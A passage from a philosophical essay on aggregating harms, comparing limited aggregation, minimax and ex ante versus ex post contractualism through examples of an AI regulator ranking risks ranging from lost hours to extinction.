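- Preventing 10,000 lost fingers beats preventing five imprisonments, by 35 million hours to 437,500.
- Preventing one death beats preventing 10,000 lost fingers, because the fingers don't count.

When all three options are open, the rule still gives an answer. The death is the strongest competing claim, so the fingers don't count and the regulator should prevent the imprisonments. Parfit, Halstead and Alastair Norcross (who argues that enough headaches can outweigh a death) think this answer makes no sense. Suppose the regulator doesn't know whether it could prevent the death. If it could, it should prevent the imprisonments, and if it couldn't, it should save the fingers. It therefore has to find out whether it could prevent the death, even though it already knows it won't. The critics also ask how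 respect for the dying person could require us to help the prisoners instead of the factory workers, when we let that person die either way.

Voorhoeve replies with an example. You have a spare room and could take in an asylum seeker for several months, which would be generous but isn't required, and you would rather live alone. Then an old friend, whose hospitality you once promised to return, asks to stay. You may no longer live alone, because that would break the promise merely for your own comfort. But you may give the room to the asylum seeker, who needs it far more. The friend's request changes what you may do even if you turn the friend down, so if you had forgotten whether the friend had asked, you ought to check. Similarly, because of the dying person's claim, you may not save the fingers instead, but you may still prevent the imprisonments.

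The example does show that an option can matter without being the one we choose. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, finds replies of this kind convincing, though he rejects limited aggregation on other grounds. He adds that even utilitarians can get cycles in what to choose. Suppose three candidates want the same prize. A utilitarian should choose Ann over Ben and Ben over Cat because those choices make other people happier, but should choose Cat over Ann because Cat would be so miserable at losing to Ann in particular that her misery outweighs other people's happiness. A cycle in which each outcome is *better* than the next is much harder to accept, and Larry Temkin has to consider such cycles because he applies limited aggregation to the goodness of outcomes.

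These replies help someone who faces one decision with a fixed set of options, but not a regulator who must publish one ordered list of AI risks. If its staff compare two of the three risks and then compare the winner with the third, whichever risk they leave until last will win. They could instead pick the best option from all three, remove it, and pick again, which would put the imprisonments first, the death second and the fingers third. But the fingers beat the imprisonments in a direct comparison, so nobody could safely use the list to decide between two of its entries. And if another agency took over the fatal risk, the regulator would have to swap the remaining two, though neither had changed.

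One way to avoid the cycle is to make the threshold absolute. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe theories that draw a fixed line and give any harm on the serious side priority over any number of harms on the other side. A lost finger then falls on the same side whatever it competes with, so no cycle can arise. Health officials in the Netherlands already use a cut-off. They measure how much a condition reduces quality of life, on a scale where a year in full health counts as 1. A condition that reduces a patient's quality of life by less than 0.1 a year has no claim on money that could save lives. Above the cut-off, the officials will pay up to €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000 for each healthy year gained, depending on how severe the condition is. The drawback is that one harm just over the line outranks any number of harms just under it, which is the same problem as in the example of the million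 broken legs.

Another response is to use different principles for judging outcomes and choosing actions. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, applies limited aggregation to what we should do, but thinks that adding is the right way to judge which outcome is worse. A regulator who agreed could publish a list based on totals and then depart from it when choosing what to act on. The list would be consistent, but readers could not treat it as a list of priorities.

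### Adding the same harm to both sides

So far each option has mostly involved one size of harm, but a single flawed AI product may kill a few people and annoy millions. Tomlin noticed that the rule is ambiguous when one option mixes harms like this. To test whether a claim is strong enough, we might compare it with the strongest claim anywhere in the choice, including claims on its own side, or only with the competing claims on the other side. Tomlin calls these anchoring by strength and anchoring by competition, and he thinks both lead to absurd results.

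Anchoring by competition can treat equal claims unequally. Suppose the regulator must choose between preventing one death and preventing five imprisonments, and should prevent the imprisonments. Each side then gains 30 lost fingers. The fingers on the death's side count because they compete with imprisonments, and that side's total rises to 455,000 hours. The fingers on the other side don't count because they compete with a death, so that side's total stays at 437,500 hours. The regulator should switch to preventing the death, although both sides have gained the same thing. It should switch even if the side with the imprisonments gains a billion lost fingers instead of 30.

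Anchoring by strength avoids this, because equal claims now face the same test. But it has a different problem, which Tomlin illustrates with a lifeboat. In the regulator's terms, suppose a crew can reach either 10,000 people who will each lose a finger or five people who each face a harm as bad as the ten-year prison term. They rightly set off towards the 10,000. Then they learn that somebody in that group is also dying. A death is now the strongest claim in the choice, so the fingers no longer count, and the crew must compare 350,000 hours for the death with 437,500 for the five. On this view they should turn around, even though the only change is that they found another person to save in the group they were heading for.

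Voorhoeve's appeal to respect doesn't help in either case. It explains why we may not pass over a dying person for the sake of people with much smaller claims. In the lifeboat case, the crew could have saved the dying person along with the people who have smaller claims, but they pass over that person because of the rule.

Tomlin tries two compromises. Under the first, a type of harm that counts in one comparison counts in all of them. Suppose we can either save one person's life or save a million people from each losing a finger, and we rightly save the life. If we add one lost finger to the dying person's side, it competes only with other lost fingers, so it counts. The million other fingers then count as well and outweigh the life, so the added claim makes its own side lose. Under the second compromise, a type of harm that is excluded from one comparison is excluded from all of them, and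 an added claim can again hurt its own side. Tomlin doubts that any test can both treat equal claims equally and guarantee that adding a claim never weakens the side it joins. He had been ready to accept limited aggregation, but these cases led him to give it up.

Others have tried to repair the view. Victor Tadros argued that relevance should be local, so that a claim can count against some opposing claims but not others in the same choice. Aart van Gils and Tomlin developed ways to do this by matching claims across the two sides. A lost finger could then help outweigh an imprisonment but never a death. Bastian Steuwer would give up adding altogether and balance relevant claims on opposite sides against each other instead of totaling them for each group. This stays closer to the idea that no one suffers the combined harm, but it still needs a threshold to determine which claims can balance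 which.

Rüger proposes a simpler rule. If one person has much more at stake than anyone whose interests conflict with theirs, we should help that person. Otherwise we should add up all the harms on each side, however small. This handles both of Tomlin's cases. In the first, a death is not much worse than ten years in prison, so the regulator adds up both sides, and the 30 fingers on each side cancel out. In the second, nobody has enough at stake to rule out adding, and the dying person adds to the larger group's total.

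But Rüger's rule makes it very easy for small harms to count. He admits that if we can save either two people from death, or one person from death and enough others from a sore throat, his rule favors the second option. One death on each side is enough to make the rule add up all the harms, and the sore throats then outweigh the second life. This is a serious problem for AI policy, because any two large AI risks are likely to include a few deaths each. A regulator comparing them by Rüger's rule would nearly always add up every harm, including mere annoyance.

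### Horton's dilemma

In *Always Aggregate*, Horton (2018) argues more generally that every form of limited aggregation leads to one of two bad results. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart (2024) illustrates both results with patients on hospital wards, and the same structure applies to the harms in the regulator example.

A regulator who can prevent either one death (side A) or 10,000 lost fingers (side B) should prevent the death. Suppose 100 imprisonments are then added to side A and only five to side B. Side A has gained far more, but if we match claims, the verdict switches to side B. The five imprisonments on side B outweigh the death, and the 10,000 fingers, at 35 million hours, then outweigh the 100 imprisonments, at 8.75 million. Rüger's rule also switches to side B, because the fingers count once a death faces imprisonments on the other side.

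Hart agrees with Horton that this result is devastating, but thinks supporters of limited aggregation can avoid it by rejecting any version that switches. That rules out at least one of van Gils and Tomlin's matching rules, and Hart argues that Steuwer's balancing fails in a similar way. Neither of Tomlin's two anchoring tests has this problem, because under both the fingers never count when a death is at stake on the other side, but they have the problems with the 30 fingers and the lifeboat instead.

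The other bad result appears when we treat the same harms as two separate choices. In one choice, preventing five imprisonments beats preventing one death. In the other, preventing 10,000 lost fingers beats preventing 100 imprisonments. If we combine the two winning options and the two losing options, we get the enlarged sides B and A, respectively. A rule that avoids the first bad result must then choose A, the combination of the losing options.

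Horton presents these results as alternatives, but Hart shows that no version of the view can avoid the second one. We can split the merged options differently. One death outweighs 10,000 lost fingers, and 100 imprisonments outweigh five, so side A wins both comparisons, whereas side B won both on the earlier split. Whichever merged option we choose therefore consists of two losing options on one of the splits. Anyone who accepts all four verdicts must deny that combining two winning options always produces a winning option.

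Hart thinks we can deny this. A football captain might pick a better player than his opponent in every position and still lose, because the other side plays better together. On this view, claims interact in a similar way, since whether a claim counts depends on which claims it competes with. The analogy explains how the combined verdict could differ from the separate ones, but it won't persuade someone who thinks people's harms matter independently. Full aggregation avoids the difficulty by giving up one of the four verdicts, that one death outweighs 10,000 lost fingers. The disagreement is over whether keeping that verdict matters more than keeping the principle about combining.

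The principle has practical value for a regulator. A risk register has to divide AI harms into categories, and the divisions are partly a matter of convenience. The Delphi study has 24 categories and could have had 20 or 30. Under full aggregation, if two risks each outrank two others, the first pair still outranks the second when we merge each pair into one entry. Under limited aggregation, the order can reverse, so officials could change a risk's priority by redrawing its boundaries.

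Horton later gave another argument, about series of decisions that involve risk, in which limited aggregation conflicts with some principles about how choices over time should fit together. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflict arises even when every outcome is certain. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they also conflict with the ordinary belief that people may sometimes put their own interests first.

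### Budgets that can be divided

In all these cases, the regulator must choose one whole option or the other. Tomlin points out that public bodies can usually divide their money, and that Voorhoeve's rule, as stated, may not apply to them. Suppose a hospital trust has $1 million. Two patients need life-saving operations at $500,000 each, and a billion people need headache pills at a tenth of a cent each. The trust can't afford to help everyone, but it could help any two individuals. So no two claims compete in Voorhoeve's sense, and the relevance test has no competing claims to compare.

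The simplest extension would compare every claim with the strongest one on the list, but this can waste money. Suppose the trust can save a dying patient very cheaply, treat a group with severe impairments at great expense, and treat a large group with mild impairments cheaply. It will save the dying patient in any case, but that patient's claim makes the mild impairments irrelevant. The rest of the money therefore goes to the severely impaired group, even though the mildly impaired group would have received it if there had been no dying patient.

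Tomlin also considers spending the money in stages, starting with the strongest claim. In his example the trust has $1 million and three kinds of patient. One person needs a life-saving treatment costing $500,000, 40 people face severe impairment at $25,000 each, and 10,000 face mild impairment at $100 each. Ten severe impairments outweigh a death, ten mild ones outweigh a severe one, and mild impairments don't count against a death. In the first stage the trust can spend $500,000 on the dying person or on 20 people with severe impairments. It chooses the 20 and then sets the dying person's claim aside. In the second stage, each $25,000 would cure one more severe impairment or 250 mild ones, so the trust spends the remaining $500,000 on curing 5,000 mild impairments.

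It is hard to say whether this treats the dying person properly. Curing ten severe impairments would have been enough to justify not saving that person, so the trust could have stopped spending on severe impairments at $250,000 and cured another 2,500 mild cases instead. But then money that could have helped to save a life would go to people whose claims are supposed to be irrelevant when weighed against that life. The trust arguably does this in the second stage anyway, since $500,000 is still enough to pay for the dying person's treatment. Tomlin found that people he discussed such cases with had conflicting intuitions, and he leaves the question open. An AI regulator dividing its staff and money among dozens of risks would face the same question every year.

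## Comparing harms that are certain with harms that are only possible

Jones's shocks, the broken legs and the lost fingers are all certain to happen unless somebody prevents them, but few AI harms are certain in this way. The experts in the Delphi study described all 24 risks with probabilities, and two of the regulator's four harms are chances of death. Before the regulator can apply the minimax rule or limited aggregation to those two, it has to decide how strong a claim someone has against a one-in-a-million risk of dying. If that claim is a millionth as strong as a claim against certain death, a claim against losing an hour on the phone outranks it. But if a claim against the risk is as strong as one against certain death, the regulator would have to ban much of what people do every day.

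### Two ways to measure a risky claim

On the ex ante view, we judge a risky act by how it changes each particular person's prospects beforehand:

1. For each person, multiply every harm they might suffer under an option by its probability, and add up the results.
2. Compare this expected loss with the same person's expected loss under the alternative. The difference is their claim.
3. Compare different people's claims, using the minimax rule or limited aggregation.

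On the ex post view, we judge the act by the harms that someone or other would end up suffering:

1. List the ways things could turn out, with their probabilities.
2. In each of them, find the person who fares worst, whoever that is, and measure that person's loss in full.
3. Discount the loss only by the probability that somebody suffers it, and do the same for the second-worst-off person, the third, and so on.
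4. Compare these claims with those on the other side. Rüger, who defends a minimax version, would choose the option against which the expected strongest complaint is weakest.

Both procedures discount for probability, but they use different probabilities. Suppose *n* people each run an independent risk *p* of a harm of size *h*. Ex ante, each person's claim has the strength *p* × *h*. Ex post, the strongest claim is

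[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] × *h*,

because the expression in brackets is the chance that at least one person suffers the harm. For the regulator's scattered risk, *p* is one in a million and *n* is 100 million. The ex ante claim is a millionth of a death, while the strongest ex post claim is so close to a whole death that the difference is negligible.

### Vaccinating 100 million children

Suppose we could vaccinate 100 million children against a disease that is serious but never fatal. The vaccine gives each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, so about 100 will die. Even if a child who dies early loses 80 years, or about 700,000 hours, the expected loss for each child is only about 42 minutes of life. If the disease would be worse for a typical child than losing 42 minutes, the vaccine improves every child's prospects, and ex ante nobody has a claim against it. Ex post, some child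 is almost certain to die, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a disease that doesn't kill. On the ex post view, the vaccine therefore seems impermissible.

Johann Frick, whose version of the ex ante view Rüger considers the best worked out, argues that it would be right to vaccinate a single child on these terms. If a second child is in the same position, it is right to vaccinate both, because their interests don't conflict. Adding more children in this way never makes vaccination wrong, yet the ex post view forbids it once the group is large enough.

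Frick also argues that if a girl is the only one to take a risky vaccine, and taking the risk was in her interest, she has no complaint when it goes badly. On the ex post view, a child who dies in a mass vaccination does have a complaint, because somebody else would probably have died otherwise. Frick thinks this amounts to combining different children's complaints, which contractualists are supposed to avoid.

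James, in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), also recommends the ex ante view, because objections based on actual outcomes would make most public policy hard to justify. He allows that the risk of killing someone on one trip to the shops may be too small for a driver to consider, but thinks a regulator who can see thousands of such trips should consider it. Rahul Kumar, a third defender, measures a person's risk by how often the harm happens to people in the same position, so people in an especially vulnerable group have a stronger complaint than others.

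The vaccination case is strong evidence against the ex post view, though Francis does not consider it decisive. One could hold that what actually happens to the children matters more than what looked good for them beforehand. Some children may already carry a gene that makes the vaccine lethal, and a guardian who knew this would refuse it.

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view for another reason. A policy of picking a few people at random for painful medical experiments, without their consent, might improve everyone's prospects, because each person would probably benefit from the research and probably escape selection. Frick answers with what he calls the decomposition test, which requires each action in a policy with several stages to be justifiable to everyone at the time someone performs it. When the experimenters come for the people they have selected, those people face a certain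 harm and can object. Vaccination passes the test because each injection, when a doctor gives it, does not worsen the child's prospects. Scanlon seems to have accepted the ex ante view in the end, since *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) reports that he had endorsed it by 2013.

### Ted and the 800 New Yorkers

The ex ante view has a serious problem of its own when some people face certain death and others only a risk. Francis imagines a lottery that will randomly pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. We can save those 800, whoever they turn out to be, or save a Californian named Ted, who will otherwise die for certain. Ted's claim has a strength of 1, while each New Yorker's has a strength of 1 in 10,000. That is too weak to count beside Ted's, so on the ex ante view we should save Ted rather than the 800.

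In a second version with far more deaths, either the lottery will kill a trillion of the quintillion people in the Andromeda galaxy, or Ted will lose his left hand. Each Andromedan's risk is again one in a million, so the ex ante view may favor saving Ted's hand over saving a trillion lives.

Frick knew of this problem and discussed a more realistic example. A miner named Gareth is trapped in a collapsed shaft, and rescuing him would use up the money for a safety improvement that would cut the other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. With 100 other miners, the improvement would save two lives on average, and many people would still rescue Gareth. With a million, it would save 20,000 on average, but Gareth would still have the strongest individual claim.

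Frick concludes that the claims of individuals are only one part of morality. We also have reasons to make people's lives go better, whoever they are, and those reasons can favor saving statistical lives. On this view, we owe it to Gareth to rescue him, but with 20,000 lives at stake we should improve the mine anyway.

This reply needs a limit because, as Lazar points out in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, if reasons of well-being can outweigh individual claims by adding up, then enough prevented headaches will outweigh a life. The reasons must therefore add up when lives are at stake on both sides and stop adding up when headaches compete with a life. Francis argues that anyone who could describe such reasons would already have a theory of limited aggregation under risk, and would no longer need the ex ante view to decide these cases. That may not follow, since Frick could still use individual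 claims to explain why Gareth comes before two statistical miners. But Frick hasn't said how many statistical lives it takes to outweigh one identified life, which a regulator would need to know.

### The case for judging outcomes

Sophia Reibetanz argued for the ex post view with the example of an unexploded mine. A hundred workers are about to till a field that contains the mine, and one of them will certainly set it off. Only you can remove it, but going out in bad weather will give you pneumonia. The worker's injury would be ten times as bad as your illness. On the ex ante view, each worker's claim is only a tenth as strong as yours, because each has a 1% chance of the injury, so you may stay in bed. Reibetanz thinks this is a mistake, because we know that someone will suffer the injury, even though we don't know who.

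James suggests that an ex ante view can treat this case as an easy rescue, in which each worker faces a substantial danger and you face only a mild illness. He would not discount each worker's claim by the exact figure of one in a hundred. This gives the right answer, but it is hard to see how it could extend to the vaccination case, where the ex ante view depends on discounting.

Otsuka built a series of cases to test how far the argument reaches, and Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses them in turn. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to Earth. One way of containing it would cost Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, his leg. The other would put 40 million Californians at risk, and Otsuka varies how:

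- **Dust.** A dust cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is.
- **Wheel.** A giant roulette wheel in the sky will pick one Californian at random and kill them.
- **Guns.** A separate gun points at each Californian and fires at random, with a probability of one in 40 million.

Otsuka thinks we should sacrifice Bob Johnson's leg in the wheel case, as in the dust case. The victim will be a real person who actually dies, so Otsuka thinks we can count that person's complaint at full strength without adding different people's claims together.

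The guns are harder for the ex post view, because there is a 37% chance that nobody dies. There is a 26% chance that at least two people die, and the expected number of deaths is one, as with the wheel. Reibetanz would apply the ex post view only when somebody is certain to suffer the harm. Steuwer objects that this makes too much depend on tiny possibilities. If a coin toss decides which of two people we harm, there is a minute chance that the coin lands on its edge and neither is harmed, but that chance can't change whether the toss is wrong. This is why the ex post procedure discounts each claim by the chance that somebody has it.

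### Would the ex post view forbid ordinary life?

Most large-scale activities eventually kill someone. Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that if people knew in advance how a policy would affect them, those it would kill would reject it, so almost every policy would be rejected. She calls this "moral gridlock", a phrase she borrows from John Broome. For example, building a bridge would be wrong if a worker was going to die on the site, because the drivers who would save time have much weaker complaints than the worker.

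Ex post theorists can partly answer this objection. A person can reject a policy only if some alternative treats nobody as badly as the policy treats that person, and banning an activity often kills people too. Without roads, for example, there would be no ambulances. This argument probably protects roads and hospitals from rejection, but not a drive to buy popcorn or an AI product that merely saves people time.

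Fried thinks the ex ante view fails as well. If people don't know how a policy will affect them, and its risks and benefits are spread evenly, each does best under the policy with the greatest total benefit. Contractualists would then recommend much the same policies as people who add up harms. This is true of vaccination, where everyone has the same prospects, but not of Ted and the New Yorkers. Fried accepts that the two approaches differ when some people know they face more danger than others, but she expects such cases to be rare for bodily harm.

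Many contractualists try to avoid the dilemma by counting harms that are certain in full and discounting those that are uncertain. Fried replies that no harm is ever certain, since even a gun held to someone's head can misfire. She adds that how certain a harm seems depends on how we describe the act. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and ten million people take it, we can describe the same vaccinations as a one-in-a-million risk or as ten deaths. We can likewise describe the regulator's scattered risk as a one-in-a-million risk per user or as about 100 deaths.

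Steuwer raises a related objection about who makes the decision. In the example, every Californian will lose a little finger to polluted groundwater unless officials add a chemical that gives each resident an independent one-in-40-million risk of death. If the state decides for everyone, the chance that somebody dies is 63%, and the ex post view may forbid the chemical. If each county decides for itself, a county of 450,000 people has only about a 1% chance of a death, and the view may allow it. Every county could then permissibly add the chemical even though the state could not add it for all of them, and each resident's risk would be the same either way. An AI regulator could likewise change the verdict on the scattered risk by leaving the decision to 10,000 towns of 10,000 people each.

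### Two compromises

Steuwer proposes an ex ante view that depends on objective chances rather than on what anyone knows. In the dust case, one Californian already has the fatal predisposition, so that person has a claim against certain death even though nobody can name them. In the wheel case, no particular person is certain to die, so each Californian has only a tiny claim. On this view, we should sacrifice Bob Johnson's leg to prevent the dust but not to stop the wheel.

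Steuwer supports the distinction with a story from the Second World War, which may not be true. Only a quarter of the bomber pilots at a Pacific air base were surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them, chosen by lot, would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed safe. The plan would have doubled the pilots' chances of survival, but they rejected it. Steuwer thinks they were right to object to a plan that doomed particular pilots. But they may have rejected it only because they dreaded knowing they were going to die. Steuwer considers a version in which the pilots take off without knowing whose planes carry the extra bombs, and finds it just as objectionable, though many people may disagree.

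The distinction would be awkward to apply to AI. Suppose a medical AI system gives a fatal dose to patients with one rare combination of conditions. Those patients are doomed, and have very strong claims. If the system instead makes fatal errors at random, patients have only very weak claims, even though the same number die. A regulator would often have to act before anyone knew which kind of fault the system had. Steuwer also has to accept that we should save Ted rather than the 800 New Yorkers if their lottery is truly random.

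Suikkanen starts from the ex post view, which bases complaints on the harm people actually suffer, and adds a complaint about the risk they were exposed to. If somebody plays Russian roulette on you, you can object to the risk even if the gun doesn't fire, and to the injury as well if it does.

Suikkanen applies this to Frick's vaccination case, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed. The strongest complaint against the second vaccine is based on a small risk of death, while a complaint against the first is based on the certainty of a paralysed leg. If the difference between the two risks matters more than the difference between paralysis and death, we should choose the second vaccine,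 as Frick thinks.

The result depends entirely on how heavily we weigh the risks. Suikkanen counts it as an advantage that some version of the view will match whatever verdicts turn out to be correct. But a view that can match any verdict gives a regulator no guidance until somebody sets the weights. The view also seems to count the paralysed leg twice, once as a harm and once as the certainty of that harm.

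### Limited aggregation with probabilities

Lazar doesn't rely on contractualism, and wants a rule precise enough to use, partly because advances in AI have created a need for formal ethical theories that can deal with risk. The rule should meet four conditions:

1. When the possible harms are of similar gravity, many small risks can outweigh one large risk.
2. No number of much smaller harms can outweigh one person's high risk of death.
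3. Enough small harms can outweigh one person's very low risk of death. Otherwise nobody could drive to the shops.
4. This can remain true when many very low risks build up until somebody is almost sure to die.

The pure ex ante view fails the first condition, as Ted's case shows, and the pure ex post view fails the fourth. Averaging over the possible outcomes fails the second. Suppose we can save either Xavier from a 99% risk of death or a billion people from a 10% chance that they all get headaches. Lazar gives a saved life a value of a million and a prevented headache a value of one. The headaches count for nothing in any outcome where Xavier would die, but they count for a billion in the one-in-1,000 chance that he would survive and everyone would get a headache. On average, preventing the headaches is therefore worth a million, while treating Xavier is worth 990,000. Averaging favors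 preventing the headaches over saving Xavier from almost certain death because of a rare outcome in which he would have survived anyway.

Lazar's solution is to measure the two sides of the comparison differently. He takes one person's risk ex ante and asks whether that person would have to bear it to prevent the harms others can be expected to suffer ex post. Nobody has to accept a 90% risk of death to prevent headaches, however many there are, so a person facing that risk has a claim that headaches can't outweigh. But Lazar thinks people do have to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death to prevent nine million headaches, so someone facing that risk has no such claim.

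Under a first version of the rule, a person keeps their claim until the expected harm to others is great enough that they would have to sacrifice themselves. If that takes 100 expected deaths, we could be allowed to spare one person a 50% risk of death instead of preventing 99 expected deaths. Under Lazar's second version, we set claims aside as soon as comparable harms to others outweigh them, and then do whatever produces the most expected well-being. If we can spare either one person a 50% risk of death or ten million people a one-in-a-million risk each, we should help the ten million, because ten expected deaths are worse than half of one.

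Lazar's rule meets all four conditions, but many contractualists would reject its method, which decides whether one person has a claim by adding up the expected harms to everybody on the other side. Lazar defends this by appealing to ordinary duties of rescue, which do seem to grow with the number of people in danger. The rule also covers only choices between two options, and Lazar admits that he needs to argue further for the view that only ex ante interests give people claims.

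### Francis's three lotteries

Francis assumes that only individuals have claims, and that the strength and relevance of a person's claim can't depend on how many other people have claims like it. Francis then uses three lotteries to challenge the ex post view. Each has 100 million tickets and one fatal number, and in each we can either stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from a broken finger.

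| Case | Who must enter | Risk to each entrant | Chance that somebody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Lottery | 99 million people with one ticket each | 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| Unfair Lottery | Ted, with 99 million tickets | 99% | 99% |
| Single-Person Fair Lottery | Bill, with one ticket | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |

In Unfair Lottery we must save Ted, because a broken finger doesn't count beside an almost certain death. The ex post view treats Fair Lottery the same way because the chance that somebody dies is the same, which implies that broken fingers don't count there either. But they clearly do count against Bill's risk. Otherwise it would be wrong to drive someone with a broken finger to hospital, since a car trip in the United States carries about a one-in-ten-million risk of a fatal injury.

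Each entrant in Fair Lottery has the same risk as Bill. On the ex post view, the fingers that count against Bill's claim stop counting when millions of other people have claims like his. Whether the fingers are relevant then depends on how many people have such claims, which the second assumption rules out.

Otsuka could reply that the strong claim in Fair Lottery belongs to whoever is going to die. Francis supposes this person is Bill. If Bill also has a strong claim when he enters alone, then whether we may drive to hospital depends on facts about the future that nobody can know. If he doesn't, his claim becomes strong only because others have entered, and the original problem returns.

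The second half of the argument is against the standard ex ante view. We should save the 800 New Yorkers rather than Ted, so a one-in-10,000 risk of death must count when weighed against a certain death. If that risk counts when eight million people face it, it must also count when only one person does, and it can't matter whether the risks are independent or all come true together. Francis then considers Deaths vs Risks of Death, in which 100 Texans face certain death and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. The New Yorkers' claims count, and 800 expected deaths outweigh 100 certain ones, so we should protect the New Yorkers.

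According to Francis, a tiny risk of death can be strong enough to count beside a certain death, yet too weak to exclude a broken finger, because a claim can be strong in three ways. Its strength can mean how much it adds to its side's total, its power to make weaker claims irrelevant, or its ability to remain relevant itself. The first two depend on the person's expected loss. The third depends on the worst harm the person might suffer, regardless of its probability.

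Suppose one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless we allow everybody in a large enough population to have a migraine. Each Californian's risk of death is too small to make the migraines irrelevant, so the view implies that we should prevent the migraines and let somebody die. Horton thinks it would be bizarre to accept this while refusing to let an identified person die to prevent the same migraines.

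Francis responds with the example of in-flight entertainment. These systems make up about 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy, and air pollution killed an estimated 3.3 million people in 2015. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making the systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year. The estimate is very rough, as Francis says, but some deaths are likely. Yet few of us think we must stop making the systems. We would feel differently if the factories leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy. But the allergy deaths could also be traced to the leak, whereas no pollution death could be traced to a seat-back screen, and that difference may explain our reactions as well as anonymity does.

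A person's risk can also depend on how we identify them. Suppose we know that Superman will die, and that he is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. We could say that one person, Superman, faces certain death, or that Clark Kent and Bruce Wayne each face a 50% risk. Francis would use each person's own assessment of the danger, which works if everyone has the same information. But this doesn't settle what to do when an AI company knows more about a danger than the people exposed to it.

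### Ranking the four harms

The regulator can now rank all four of its harms, including the two that are only risks. Counting a certain death as 1, the strongest claims are:

| Harm | Strongest claim ex ante | Strongest claim ex post |
|---|---|---|
| The ten named people | 1 | 1 |
| The extinction risk | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| The lost hour | about 0.000003 | about 0.000003 |
| The scattered risk | 0.000001 | almost 1 |

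Moving from the ex ante to the ex post view changes only how the scattered risk is treated. The extinction risk is still discounted, because it is correlated across people and there is only a one-in-10,000 chance that anyone dies of it.

For Francis's view we need two figures per person, which we can give in hours of life:

| Harm | Expected loss per person | Worst possible loss per person | Total expected loss |
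|---|---|---|---|
| The ten named people | 350,000 | 350,000 | 3.5 million |
| The extinction risk | 35 | 350,000 | 280 billion |
| The lost hour | 1 | 1 | 100 million |
| The scattered risk | 0.35 | 350,000 | 35 million |

The greatest power to exclude other claims belongs to the ten named people, at 350,000 hours each. Claims against the extinction risk and the scattered risk remain relevant, since the people exposed could lose just as much. The lost hour drops out. Adding up what remains puts the extinction risk first. If we remove each winner and choose again, we get the last row of this table:

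| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Extinction risk | Lost hour | Scattered risk | Ten named people |
| Minimax or limited aggregation, ex ante | Ten named people | Extinction risk | Lost hour | Scattered risk |
| Minimax, ex post | Ten named people and scattered risk (tied) | – | Extinction risk | Lost hour |
| Limited aggregation, ex post | Scattered risk | Ten named people | Extinction risk | Lost hour |
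| Francis's view | Extinction risk | Scattered risk | Ten named people | Lost hour |

The rows for limited aggregation use the earlier threshold of one-fiftieth. In this example, the choice between ex ante and ex post matters more than the choice between the minimax rule and limited aggregation. The two rules give the same order ex ante, and ex post they differ only over whether about 100 deaths outweigh ten or tie with them. But moving from ex ante to ex post takes the scattered risk from last place to first or joint first.

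Francis's view matches full aggregation on the extinction risk but not on the lost hour. Its ranking is less stable than it appears in the table, because the lost hour is excluded only when the ten named people are on the list. In a direct choice between the lost hour and the scattered risk, the strongest claim competing with a lost hour is an expected loss of 0.35 hours, which is too weak to exclude it. The lost hour therefore takes priority, by 100 million hours to 35 million. The pairwise rankings form a cycle in which the scattered risk takes priority over the ten named people, the ten named people over the lost hour, and the lost hour over the scattered risk.

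Lazar's second rule leads to the same cycle, assuming people must put up with an hour on the phone to prevent 100 deaths and must accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to save 100 million others an hour each. Under either rule, if a hospital fixed its faulty system so that the ten patients were safe, the regulator would have to move the lost hour above the scattered risk in its ranking. The cycle disappears if an hour on hold is only a tenth as bad as an hour cut from the end of a life, because the scattered risk then takes priority in the direct comparison as well.

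## Small reductions in the chance of an AI catastrophe

On the standard ex ante and ex post views, the ten named patients have stronger claims than anyone facing the extinction risk, even though that risk means losing 80,000 times as many expected hours of life. The example also favored extinction prevention by assuming that the regulator could remove the whole risk, whereas donors and governments can usually make a catastrophe only slightly less likely. The philosopher Emma Curran argues that this makes the claims in favor of such work so weak that anyone who objects to adding up harms should usually spend the money on something else.

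Curran argues against longtermism, which holds that the most important thing about many of our choices is how they affect the very distant future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two of its best-known defenders, give 100 trillion as a conservative estimate of how many people are still to come. With that many people, even a tiny improvement in each person's prospects adds up to an enormous total. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) gave the first version of her argument, and the 2025 paper develops it. She accepts the longtermists' arithmetic and grants that future people have the same kind of claims as people alive now.

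### Ten patients or a safer country

In Curran's main example, a philanthropist named Arthur can afford one of two projects. He can pay for the treatment of ten patients, who will certainly die without it and almost certainly survive with it. Or he can fund AI security research that would protect a country of 100 million people. They share a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all during their lifetimes, and his donation would halve it to five in ten million. The expected number of lives saved is

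100,000,000 × 5/10,000,000 = 50,

which is forty more than the treatment would save.

The people in this country could be alive today. Curran uses them to represent people in the far future, because we can rarely be confident of changing that future. But the argument applies to any shared risk that a donor can reduce only slightly.

Under full aggregation, Arthur should fund the research. On the ex ante view without aggregation, he should treat the patients, however many people live in the country. Each patient's claim is almost as strong as a claim against certain death, while each citizen's claim is only one two-millionth as strong.

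Limited aggregation would let us add up the citizens' claims if they were relevant to the patients' claims. Curran gives three reasons to think they aren't. First, if we look only at people's prospects, nobody experiences the sum of 100 million tiny improvements, just as nobody feels the combined frustration of all the football fans. Second, it seems disrespectful to weigh such small changes in risk when ten people are about to die. Third, the citizens' claims fail the sacrifice test.

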